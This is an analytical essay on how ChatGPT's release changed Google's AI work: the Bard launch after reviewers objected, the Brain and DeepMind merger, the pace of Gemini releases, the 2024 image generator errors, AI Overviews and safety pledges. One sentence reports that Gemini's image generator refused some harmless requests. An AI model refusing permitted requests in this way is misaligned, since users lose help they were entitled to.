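Much of the evidence about what happened to launch review comes from Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), published a month after Bard opened and based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. According to these employees, Google's leaders decided in December 2022 that the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if the company called them "experiments". That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles and said that some compromises might be necessary.

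Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for release. Gennai told the meeting that child safety still had to reach 100 per cent. For "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, she said a product might not have to reach 99 per cent, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch. Bloomberg does not explain how Google calculates these scores, so it is hard to know how many more biased answers the lower figure would allow. But she was describing a lower standard, not just faster paperwork, and she gave the pace of releases as the reason.

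In February an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death.

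In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that concluded Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, Gennai overruled it. Two years later, Wired also reported that Google had shortened the launch review and overruled objections, which Google disputed. Gennai told Bloomberg in a statement that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the result to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged it appropriate to go ahead with "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

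The two versions disagree about who decided but agree on most of the rest. Gennai did not say that her team had found Bard ready, or that anyone had persuaded the reviewers to change their minds. In both versions, reviewers whose job was to look for harm advised against the launch, and more senior people went ahead. This is not improper in itself, since reviewers advise and executives decide, and a reviewer who can see only a product's risks will sometimes be wrong about it. But executives had chosen caution when they judged similar chatbots in 2020 and 2021.

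Other findings by Bloomberg suggest that the change was smaller. Ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except those for cloud customers and for research in sensitive areas such as biometrics. Google therefore had no strict general procedure to remove, and its earlier restraint must have depended heavily on what its executives wanted. The ethics staff had also been losing influence since Google pushed out Gebru and Mitchell, almost two years before ChatGPT. One former employee said managers routinely discouraged work on fairness as a distraction from "real work". The January 2023 layoffs took at least three people from the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programmes. But Alphabet was cutting 12,000 jobs after hiring too many people during the pandemic, and would probably have made cuts whatever OpenAI did.

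Bloomberg's sources were also not a random sample. Several of those it named had left Google after disputes, and people who are happy with a decision seldom go to a reporter about it. Some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "positive changes" in the code red. Another former employee said that before it, engineers had little access to Google's most advanced models and often tried out ideas on other companies' models instead. Arvind Jain, a former distinguished engineer at Google, described the search team before ChatGPT as being in "maintenance mode", according to Bloomberg Businessweek, though he had left in 2014.

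Google opened Bard, which it called an experiment, on 21 March to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). One early user got Bard to say that Google was a monopoly and that the government should break it up. The public's reaction was mild. ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users by then, and many people who had tried both thought Bard was worse. No one has tied a serious injury to the advice that alarmed Bard's testers, but the executives who approved the launch could not have known that in advance.

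### How much sooner, and how much less ready

On 16 October 2025, at a conference of the software company Salesforce, Pichai estimated what Google would have done without ChatGPT. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had reminded him that Google was the "absolute leader in AI" until a little company in San Francisco overtook it, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Pichai credited OpenAI with putting a chatbot out first and said that, in a different world, Google would "probably" have launched its own "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had a lot of issues and that releasing it at that point carried a lot of risk, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*.

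Taken at face value, Pichai's estimate means that ChatGPT changed the condition of the product more than its launch date. But the estimate is vague, because he did not say when the few months began or what sort of chatbot he had in mind. If he was counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they ended at about the time Bard opened, and ChatGPT would hardly have changed the date. If he meant a few months after Bard's opening, the launch would have come in the middle or second half of 2023. Google was also already planning a third version of AI Test Kitchen for its May conference. If he meant that, he may be entirely right, but his remark has no bearing on when Google would have let everyone ask LaMDA anything.

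Pichai also had reasons to describe the gap as short. He ran Google during the years when it refused to release its chatbots. If the company was a few months from launching, those refusals delayed it a little and embarrassed it a good deal, but if it was years away, they look like one of the larger misjudgements in the industry's history. A short gap also suits Google's answer to the Justice Department's theory that it withheld the technology to protect search, because a company about to launch a chatbot was not withholding the technology.

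He returned to the subject in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He told Collison that the history was "a bit misunderstood". According to PPC Land, he said that Google had conceived the product that became ChatGPT, in the form of LaMDA, but that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "had a higher bar" for quality. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) took him to be arguing that Google had chosen not to go first. His account is hard to reconcile with his estimate of the year before, because the worse the internal chatbot was and the higher Google's bar, the longer the chatbot would have needed to meet it.

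Google might not have needed long to fix toxicity alone. LaMDA's developers had already made its replies safer by filtering them, and the complaints about Bard in 2023 were mostly about false and dangerous information rather than abuse. Falsehood was harder to fix, because no company in 2023 knew how to stop a chatbot making things up, and the best models still do it. If Google had insisted that an open chatbot be as reliable as its search engine, it would not have launched one even after a few more years of work. For Pichai's estimate to be right, Google would soon have had to lower that standard on its own initiative.

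Google showed little sign that it was about to release a chatbot to the general public. Executives had repeatedly refused to release the company's chatbots, and four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Ghahramani, a vice president of research, was still saying "not at this stage". He would be unlikely to say this about a product that Google expected to release by the spring. However, the slow widening of AI Test Kitchen and DeepMind's plans for a small trial of Sparrow do suggest that restricted products were coming in 2023.

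Pichai also said that he was excited when ChatGPT launched because he "knew the window had shifted", which counts against him. Bloomberg's sources described the same shift, saying that Google's leaders decided in December that the public would forgive an "experiment". This suggests that Google lowered its standard because ChatGPT had shown that it could. Without ChatGPT, Google would have kept its earlier standard until something else changed what the public would accept.

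It therefore still seems reasonable to guess from Google's earlier pace that it would have released a restricted LaMDA product first and an open chatbot in 2024 or later. The first half is fairly safe, because Google was already working on such products. The second is much less so, because it depends on whether another company would have had a success in the meantime. You.com and Perplexity were already offering search through a chatbot when the Times reported Google's plans in January 2023, and Character.AI had been in public testing since September 2022, but none of them had prompted a visible response from Google. To prompt one, a competitor would have needed something like ChatGPT's million users in six days.

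The case that ChatGPT changed the conditions of release does not depend on any of these dates. Google sped up its reviews, proposed a lower threshold for fairness and launched against its reviewers' advice, and the people who described these steps linked them to the race. Even if Pichai is right that Google was only months from launching, it would not have launched that version of Bard under those rules. Google still kept its full standard for child safety, used a waiting list and started with a weaker model than it had available. It mainly gave up the requirement that a chatbot carrying its name be right most of the time about things that matter, which had kept its chatbots from the public since 2020.

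## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

When Google opened Bard to the public, its two AI laboratories were still separate, in time zones eight hours apart, and each was building its own language models. Thirty days later, Pichai announced that he was merging them. At least one Google executive says he was arguing for closer work between the laboratories before ChatGPT came out.

### Why Google had two laboratories

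Google Brain developed inside Google, where Jeff Dean began working on neural networks in late 2011. He was convinced that they should train much larger ones, he recalls in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google because their research would need far more computing power, he told Patel in the July 2023 interview *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. Before the purchase, Dean flew to London, sat through 13 half-hour talks and then asked to see the code, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. DeepMind had fewer than about 60 people at the time.

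Under the purchase agreement, DeepMind would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with all the mental abilities of a person. It worked first on games, because a score quickly shows whether a method works, and later on science. Brain's work was closer to Google's products. DeepMind also had a group that put its research into those products, and Hassabis counts hundreds of launches. But Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a place for ideas that might have no direct use to the company.

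The two labs were also managed differently. DeepMind let researchers follow their own ideas until its managers chose a goal, and then put everyone on a single codebase. Hassabis had brought this "strike team" method from his career in video games, and DeepMind used it for its Go program and for AlphaFold, its protein program. Brain had nothing like it, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. Researchers at Brain each had a quota of computing power. A former vice president of engineering at OpenAI, who later worked at Google, thought Google fell behind because it divided its computing power among researchers, while OpenAI would put everything into one model. Dean told Latent Space that he "would somewhat agree".

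### What the division cost

By 2022 Google was funding several versions of the same project. Dean lists large language models at Brain and models elsewhere in Brain and Google Research that handled images as well as text. He also lists DeepMind's language model, Chinchilla, and its Flamingo model, which answers questions about images. DeepMind published Chinchilla within about a week of Google announcing PaLM, another language model. These efforts split Google's chips, and Dean complained that they also split its best people and ideas.

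Some of this duplication was useful, because two laboratories with different tastes will try more methods when nobody knows which will work. Hassabis told Patel that letting "many flowers bloom" had served Google well since its founding. Koray Kavukcuoglu, an early DeepMind researcher who became its chief technology officer, says the organisation of a team mattered much less ten years ago, when AI research was mostly exploration. It began to matter when a single model needed many researchers and a large share of the company's chips, because dividing these between two laboratories meant that each could build only a smaller model.

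### DeepMind's attempts to gain independence

Google could have removed the duplication at any time after 2014, but DeepMind's leaders had been pushing to stay separate. They had sold the company on the condition that Google would not use its technology for weapons and that an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, was the most eager of them to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong.

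DeepMind's managers later negotiated for a more independent structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the talks, in which the managers' proposals included a partial spin-out from Google and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work, making it less independent than the committee in the terms of sale. Google also had a financial reason to keep DeepMind. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, it was covering the laboratory's large losses and badly wanted some return on them.

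Nineteen months before ChatGPT, Google had decided that DeepMind would not leave, but it had not decided to absorb the lab. DeepMind kept its own chief executive and research agenda, and Alphabet continued to count it among its experimental ventures, the "Other Bets".

### From advice to merger

James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, says he told Pichai months before ChatGPT's release that Brain and DeepMind should work together. Dean reached the same view and argued in a memo that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". He told Latent Space that the memo was one page long, but in May 2026 he said it was half a page and that Google should probably release the memo.

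Dean doesn't date the memo in either interview. The duplicated projects he names include Chinchilla and Flamingo, which DeepMind published in spring 2022. He also says he was helping to steer PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023, before he concluded that the split was silly. If he remembers the order correctly, he probably wrote the memo between the middle of 2022 and early 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period.

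After ChatGPT's release, Dean, Hassabis and Manyika took a plan for a single joint model to the board. Dean named it Gemini, Latin for "twins", after the two laboratories, and liked that the name also referred to the NASA programme that prepared the way for Apollo. Oriol Vinyals, who had led work on general-purpose models at DeepMind, believes the project started in early 2023. *Gemini*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, places the start slightly later. It cites a report by The Information that work had begun "in recent weeks", after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT, and that Google was using tens of thousands of its own AI chips. Both dates could be right, since board approval, the arrival of the first staff and the first large training run could easily be two or three months apart.

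Ynetnews' *AI wars* described the merger as a reconciliation between laboratories that had been hostile for years, mostly because of disagreements about ethical oversight. It said they came together because each would have needed enormous computing power to build its own competitor to GPT-4. Hassabis has played down the hostility, telling Patel that the two cultures were more alike than the press had reported and that their researchers had worked together on projects for a decade.

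In February 2023 Alphabet announced that it would stop reporting DeepMind under Other Bets and count it as a corporate cost, because other parts of the business were now using its technology. By April the two laboratories had a joint model and DeepMind had lost its separate line in the accounts, and the merger put both laboratories under one head.

### The reasons Google gave

Pichai announced the merger on 20 April 2023 in a note to staff that Google published (Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*). He wrote that AI was progressing faster than ever, that a single team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress", and that it would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Dean became chief scientist, and his first project was to be a series of powerful models that could handle several kinds of input. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*,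 Hassabis (2023) called for faster work and simpler decision-making, and mentioned that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their work "over recent months".

Neither man mentioned OpenAI, Microsoft or ChatGPT. Alba and Love, reporting the same day, called the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Two people familiar with the matter told them that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams, which doesn't necessarily contradict Pichai's description of the new role as "elevated".

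The official statements and the reporting both give speed and computing power as reasons for the merger, and everyone involved has repeated them since. The claim about safety has much less support. Hassabis announced a scientific board to oversee the research, but neither his note nor Pichai's described a new safety check or gave anyone the power to delay a model. Pichai left research on responsible AI with Google Research, now under Manyika, outside the unit that would build the most powerful systems. He announced the merger the day after Bloomberg reported that Google had overruled its own reviewers to launch Bard, so he had a reason to use the word "responsible" often.

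Hassabis has described OpenAI's part in the merger in different ways. When Patel suggested in July 2023 that Google had merged the laboratories in reaction to ChatGPT and Bing, Hassabis accepted the order of events but called the link "more indirect". He said that ChatGPT had shown that the public wanted such products, and that the leaders had concluded together that Google should concentrate its efforts. He was blunter in private, telling Mallaby that this was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". TBPN Digest dates a version of the remark to the week ChatGPT went viral, and *Book review* dates it to five months later, around the time of the merger. On either date, the remark makes OpenAI's effect look quite direct.

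### Timing or kind

At first, ChatGPT seems to have changed only the timing of the merger. Manyika gave his advice before ChatGPT came out, and the duplication he and Dean objected to was real and growing more expensive. In February 2026, Hassabis said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). A company without enough compute for both would eventually have to choose between them, even if it had no rival.

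But how much computing power a company needs depends on what it is trying to build. In the spring of 2022, Google had enough for both PaLM and Chinchilla. It no longer had enough for two projects once each had to match GPT-4, the standard OpenAI had set. Without that standard, Google might have kept training two sets of good but smaller models for several years, and Dean might have kept complaining about the waste.

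The disputes over DeepMind's autonomy also make an early merger less likely. DeepMind's managers had spent years trying to loosen their ties to Google, until they failed in 2021. Google owned the laboratory and could have imposed a merger, but researchers who objected could have left, and the researchers were most of what Google had bought. ChatGPT made the merger easier to accept because it gave both sides a common opponent and the new unit would work on the company's most urgent project. Hassabis would also lead the unit, and Pichai could hardly have offered him as much without the pressure to compete with ChatGPT.

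Manyika's account is limited evidence. He gave it after the merger had come to look like a success, when an early recommendation would reflect well on him. He also advised only that the two laboratories work together, not that they merge. Large companies often fail to act on sensible proposals, and there is no sign that Pichai acted on this one before December 2022.

A few documents could settle most of this:

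- Manyika's advice as he gave it, if he or Pichai wrote it down, would show whether he meant a joint project, shared chips or a merger.
- Dean's memo, with its date and the replies, would show whether he was reacting to ChatGPT and who objected.
- The papers for the board would show whether the three executives presented Gemini as an answer to OpenAI or as a way to stop wasting chips.
- Google's plan for dividing its computing power in 2023, in whatever form it stood before 30 November 2022, would probably be the most useful. If managers had already set chips aside for a joint model, ChatGPT changed little except the date. If Brain and DeepMind still had separate shares, the advice had not yet cost anyone anything.

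Without ChatGPT, Google would probably still have trained a joint model by about 2025, because the cost of separate ones was rising and senior people on both sides could see it. A full merger under one chief executive is much less certain. It might have come years later, or the two laboratories might have stayed separate and shared a project. ChatGPT therefore seems to have sped up the joint model, but it may well be the reason DeepMind lost its separate standing.

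### What the merger changed

The merger's most immediate effect was that Google stopped dividing its chips between competing language models and concentrated them on Gemini, which it first released in December 2023. A year after the merger, in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited it with helping to speed up the Gemini models. He said Google had also unified the teams that run its AI infrastructure, partly to allocate computing better. Hassabis brought the strike-team method from DeepMind and applied it to former Brain researchers too. Mallaby considers this a large part of why the merger worked when many people expected it to fail. The merger's effects are hard to separate from those of Google's other changes at the time, such as spending far more on chips and bringing Brin back to work with the engineers.

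Other research had to compete with Gemini. A strike team takes people off open-ended projects, and Hassabis told Patel that even a company of Google's size had to "pick our bets carefully" and remove overlapping work. He has told Mallaby several times that building Gemini is no longer a distraction from research on AGI, so presumably it once seemed to be one. Google does not publish how it divides its chips between projects, so the loss to other research cannot be measured. The company later also tightened its rules on what its researchers could publish. Google Research kept its work on quantum computing, health and climate.

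DeepMind had been the part of Google most like a safety-focused lab. Its founders had bargained over weapons and oversight before they sold the company, and its original job was research, not products. After April 2023, the same people were responsible for keeping Google competitive with OpenAI. Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting directly to Pichai (Sen, 2026, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*). Today's Google DeepMind is therefore a poor guide to what Google would have been like without OpenAI, because the lab's job has changed. Without the race, DeepMind might still have been a partly independent research institute in London with some influence over how carefully the rest of Google handled AI, though its defeat in 2021 suggests that this influence was already limited.

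## The pace of Gemini releases, 2023 to 2026

Google announced the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, less than eight months after it merged its laboratories into a single team, which Pichai had promised would speed up progress. It announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September 2026. Since ChatGPT came out, Google has announced its most capable language models about two and a half times as often as before. The wait between announcing a model and letting the public use it has changed by a much larger factor, falling from a year or more to about two weeks on average.

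### From announcement to public use

The table below covers Google's main language models. A model counts as public once ordinary users or developers in at least one country could sign up or pay to ask it anything, so the three narrow demonstrations in AI Test Kitchen do not count. Most of the dates after 2023 come from Google's developer release notes and announcements. Adiwardana and Luong announced Meena, and The Next Web (2021) reported on LaMDA the day Google first showed it.

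| Model | Announced | Open to the public | Gap in days | Days since the previous announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 28 January 2020 | never | – | – |
| LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | 21 March 2023, in Bard | 672 | 476 |
| PaLM | 4 April 2022 | spring 2023, in Bard | about 360 | 321 |
| PaLM 2 | 10 May 2023 | same day, in Bard | 0 | 401 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 64 | 210 |
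| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 54 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | same day | 0 | 300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | same day | 0 | 104 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | same day | 0 | 238 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | same day | 0 | 93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 | 223 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 13 | 28 |

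Google announced three of these models before ChatGPT, and the public could not freely use any of them when ChatGPT came out. When Google announced LaMDA, 9to5Google reported that the model was not yet in any product, though Google hoped to use it eventually in Assistant, Search and its office software. Of the nine models Google has announced since ChatGPT, it opened five to the public on the day it announced them, and the average wait for all nine was 16 days. The longest wait was for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google held back for more safety testing while it put the smaller Gemini Pro into Bard immediately.

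These gaps would be longer if only stable versions counted. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and issued the stable version 84 days later. It never issued a stable version of Gemini 3 Pro. It shut down the preview after 111 days and sent developers to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also a preview. Google had also called Bard an experiment, and it has since put that label or a similar one on most of its leading models.

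Once Google ran a public chatbot, it could add each new model as soon as the model was ready, and it gained little by waiting, so the same-day releases do not need separate explanations. The important decision was to open Bard in March 2023, and ChatGPT is the best explanation for it.

A short wait between announcement and general release returned in autumn 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Google first gave it to trusted cybersecurity defenders through a limited-access scheme called Fairwind, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026). It opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, the date of a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google followed the same pattern with Carbon, a stronger model based on Argon, announcing it on 28 October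 in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and releasing it on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that a version with fewer guardrails remained limited to Fairwind.

A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so the head start presumably gave defenders time to fix the flaws. Google was evidently still willing to wait when it saw a specific danger. But 13 days is short, and Google had already claimed credit for Carbon by publishing its test results with the announcement. The public release was also narrower than Bard's, which had been free, because consumers needed a subscription costing at least $100 a month to use Carbon (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

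### How often new models appeared

The two intervals before ChatGPT, from Meena to LaMDA and from LaMDA to PaLM, average 398 days, or about 13 months. The eight intervals from PaLM 2 to Carbon average 158 days, a little over five months. Neither average includes the 401 days between PaLM and PaLM 2, because ChatGPT was released during that interval.

The earlier average is a weak baseline because it rests on only two intervals, and it probably makes Google look slower than it was. DeepMind announced its own large language models in the same years, including Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla at about the same time as PaLM. Counting them would shorten the average considerably.

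The later average also depends on counting versions such as 1.5 and 3.1. The first models of the whole-numbered generations, Gemini 1.0, 2.0, 3 and 4, came 371, 342 and 316 days apart, an average of about 11 months. Google chooses its version numbers partly for marketing, but in some cases they reflect a technical difference. Google describes Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon as new models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro. If only whole-numbered generations are counted, Google produces a new one only slightly more often than it announced a new model before ChatGPT.

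Most of the extra releases came between generations. Google released 11 general-purpose Gemini language models between January and November 2026, compared with five or six in all of 2024, depending on whether an experimental reasoning version counts. All of the 11 except Argon were adaptations of earlier models. Google had been releasing its smaller, cheaper Flash models four to eight months apart. In 2026 it released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, 3.6 on 21 July, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September, so the last two intervals were 23 and 20 days. It released larger models less regularly, and delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had planned to release before Gemini 4.

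Google also now phases out models sooner. It deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, telling developers to stop relying on it, 56 days after releasing it. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices, the company announced on 1 December 2026 that it would deprecate Argon too, seven weeks after opening it to the public. Google may replace a model before outside researchers can finish a study that takes a few months.

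### Google's dates beside OpenAI's

Google and OpenAI have often launched products within days of each other:

| Google | OpenAI | Who was earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February 2024 | Sora, a video generator, announced 15 February 2024 | same day |
| I/O developer conference, 14 May 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI, by 1 day |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 December 2024 | Sora opened to the public, 9 December 2024 | OpenAI, by 2 days |
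| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | o3 announced, 20 December 2024 | Google, by 1 day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Image generation in GPT-4o, 25 March 2025 | same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | OpenAI, by 1 day |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | OpenAI, by 6 days |

A frontier model takes months to train and test, so although these releases look like a race, Google cannot have built Gemini 2.5 Flash in reply to a product that came out the day before. At most, a company can bring forward or hold back the announcement of a model that is almost ready. OpenAI may sometimes have been the one timing its announcements this way. Google had published the date of its May 2024 conference weeks in advance, so OpenAI knew it was launching GPT-4o the day before Google's biggest event of the year.

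Some of the matches would have happened by accident. If OpenAI made one notable launch a month, on random days, a given date would have about a 21 per cent chance of falling within three days of a launch. With two launches a month, the chance would be about 37 per cent. Google announced five of the models in the first table between December 2023 and November 2025, so one or two of them should have come that close by luck. Three did, but with so few cases the difference means little. The number of matches also depends on which launches are included. Leaving out Sora, which makes videos and hardly competes with Gemini 1.5 Pro, would remove one match, and including a coding model that OpenAI released the day after Gemini 3 Pro would add one.

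The launch days also follow a pattern. Google holds its developer conference every May, and both Google and OpenAI like to make announcements before the Christmas holidays. Their researchers read the same papers, train on broadly similar hardware and sometimes change employers, so the two companies can often build a new kind of model at about the same time.

The delay between comparable products is more informative because it runs to months, long enough for one company to react to the other. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Google made its answer, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, available to the public 331 days later. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Google released its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 98 days later. Google was sometimes first. In December 2024 it launched Deep Research, which searches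 the web and writes a report, and OpenAI launched a tool with the same name 53 days later. In late 2025 OpenAI declared its own "code red" two weeks after Gemini 3 appeared, as Axios reported in *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025).

OpenAI therefore probably set the standard that Google was trying to meet in 2023 and much of 2024. After that, the two companies were reacting to each other, and both faced other competitors. When Google released three smaller models in July 2026, Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reported that all the major developers, including Chinese ones, were releasing models faster, and described Google as almost quiet compared with Anthropic and OpenAI. Three months later, Google said that Gemini 4 Carbon showed "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward". Constantin's *Gemini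 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026) compared Carbon with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Franzen compared its price with those of two Claude models. Estimating Google's pace in 2026 without OpenAI would also require estimating Anthropic's pace without OpenAI.

### Other causes of the faster pace

Google's model releases would probably have become more frequent even with weaker competition. Better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a model of a given quality, so a company with a fixed budget can train more models. Google's budget also grew, and after Google Brain and DeepMind merged, it put its computing power into one family of models.

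The cheapest way to release more models is to derive them from an existing one, which takes much less computing than starting again. A laboratory can train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, which is called distillation, or continue training an old model on new material. Two smaller versions of Carbon followed within eight days of its public release. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks on 12 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented one for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost on 18 November. A company that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people wants such models whether or not it has a rival, because they save money on every answer.

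These causes are partly connected to OpenAI. Google merged its laboratories and bought more chips partly to compete, and it has hundreds of millions of chatbot users because it released a chatbot. The falling cost of training is the most independent cause, since it depends on advances across the industry, and it could explain much of the rise in the number of models. It does not explain why Google began releasing its models to the public, because LaMDA already existed and had cost the same to train whether or not the public could use it.

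### The image generator of February 2024

According to Quartz, Sissie Hsiao, who ran the Gemini app, told Wired that Google had asked for "quality over speed, but fast" when it developed its chatbot. That instruction doesn't make clear whether to delay a release when a reviewer wants another month.

On 1 February 2024, Google added an image generator to Bard, a week before renaming it Gemini. OpenAI had offered image generation in ChatGPT since October 2023. Google's generator used a successor to Imagen, the model Google had withheld in 2022. Reviewers had reportedly asked for more time before the launch.

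An image generator trained on pictures from the web tends to repeat their stereotypes, for example by drawing most doctors as white men. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Users who asked for German soldiers in 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and Gemini made similar errors with popes and the American founding fathers. It had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

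Google suspended pictures of people on 22 February, three weeks after the launch. In a memo to staff recounted by Big Technology, Pichai called the episode "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing. Hassabis said he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks. Google began to restore it on 28 August, after 188 days, with a new image model and at first only for paying users. It still refused to make realistic pictures of identifiable people or of children.

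A few more weeks of testing would probably have caught the fault, since users discovered it by asking for ordinary historical scenes. Brin said soon afterwards that the failure was mostly due to a lack of thorough testing. Critics of Google blamed the politics of its staff, and if they were right, a longer review by the same people might have approved the same product. But even a reviewer who fully shared the aim of showing a range of people would have seen that a Black Nazi soldier was a mistake. The reviewers' requests do not show that they had this fault in mind, and the same review might have missed a subtler one.

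Without OpenAI, Google would probably have released an image generator for general use later, given how long it held back Imagen. It might still have overcorrected for bias, which it had cited in 2022 as one reason for caution. The most plausible effect of the competition is that Google had less time to notice the overcorrection before release.

Big Technology reported in late 2025 that Google had made fewer embarrassing mistakes that year even though it had worked faster. People inside the company attributed the change to Pichai's tone after the failures of 2024. He had also reorganised teams. But embarrassing mistakes include only those that outsiders notice and find ridiculous, and during the same period Google published some of its safety reports late.

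### AI Overviews

On 14 May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a Gemini model, above the links in its search results in the United States. Within days people were sharing an answer that recommended eating a small rock every day and another that suggested putting glue on pizza. The advice about rocks came from a satirical article. Google then showed the summaries for fewer kinds of questions and relied less on satire and ordinary users' posts in writing them.

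Google had tested a version of this product with volunteers for a year, so it had not rushed it as it had rushed Bard. The errors still got through, perhaps because volunteers ask fewer and less unusual questions than the American public. Extra time therefore does not guarantee that a company finds a fault before its users do.

AI Overviews were a bigger commercial risk than Bard, because Google had kept Bard separate from search. Executives had once feared that AI answers would reduce clicks on advertisements, but search revenue has since grown. It reached $56.56 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 15 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Big Technology, and a third more than in the last quarter of 2022. Google says that people search more because they like the AI answers. Google also had decades of experience selling advertisements beside search results, which would help it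 whatever form the answers took.

By May 2026 Google was rebuilding the search box to handle long conversations as well as short queries, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) describes how Google was also rapidly developing ways to use AI to earn more from advertising. If Google's executives had expected these developments in 2021, they would have had much less commercial reason to withhold LaMDA from the public, though its errors would have worried them just as much.

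## Safety reports, publication and public pledges since 2023

The evidence that Google hurried its reviews of Bard and its image generator comes largely from anonymous insiders. Outsiders can check Google's dated safety reports, research papers and public promises, which show a more mixed record. Since 2022 Google has become more secretive about its research and has dropped a promise about weapons, but it has adopted new formal safety rules.

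### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A model card is a short document describing how a developer built and tested a model, and the model's limitations. Google researchers led by Margaret Mitchell proposed the format in a 2019 paper. For a frontier model, the card usually also covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

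Google has promised governments at least twice to publish this kind of information. In July 2023, it and other leading AI companies pledged at the White House to report on every major public release more powerful than existing models (Fortune, 2025). On 21 May 2024, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report its capabilities and limitations publicly, and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in the testing (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

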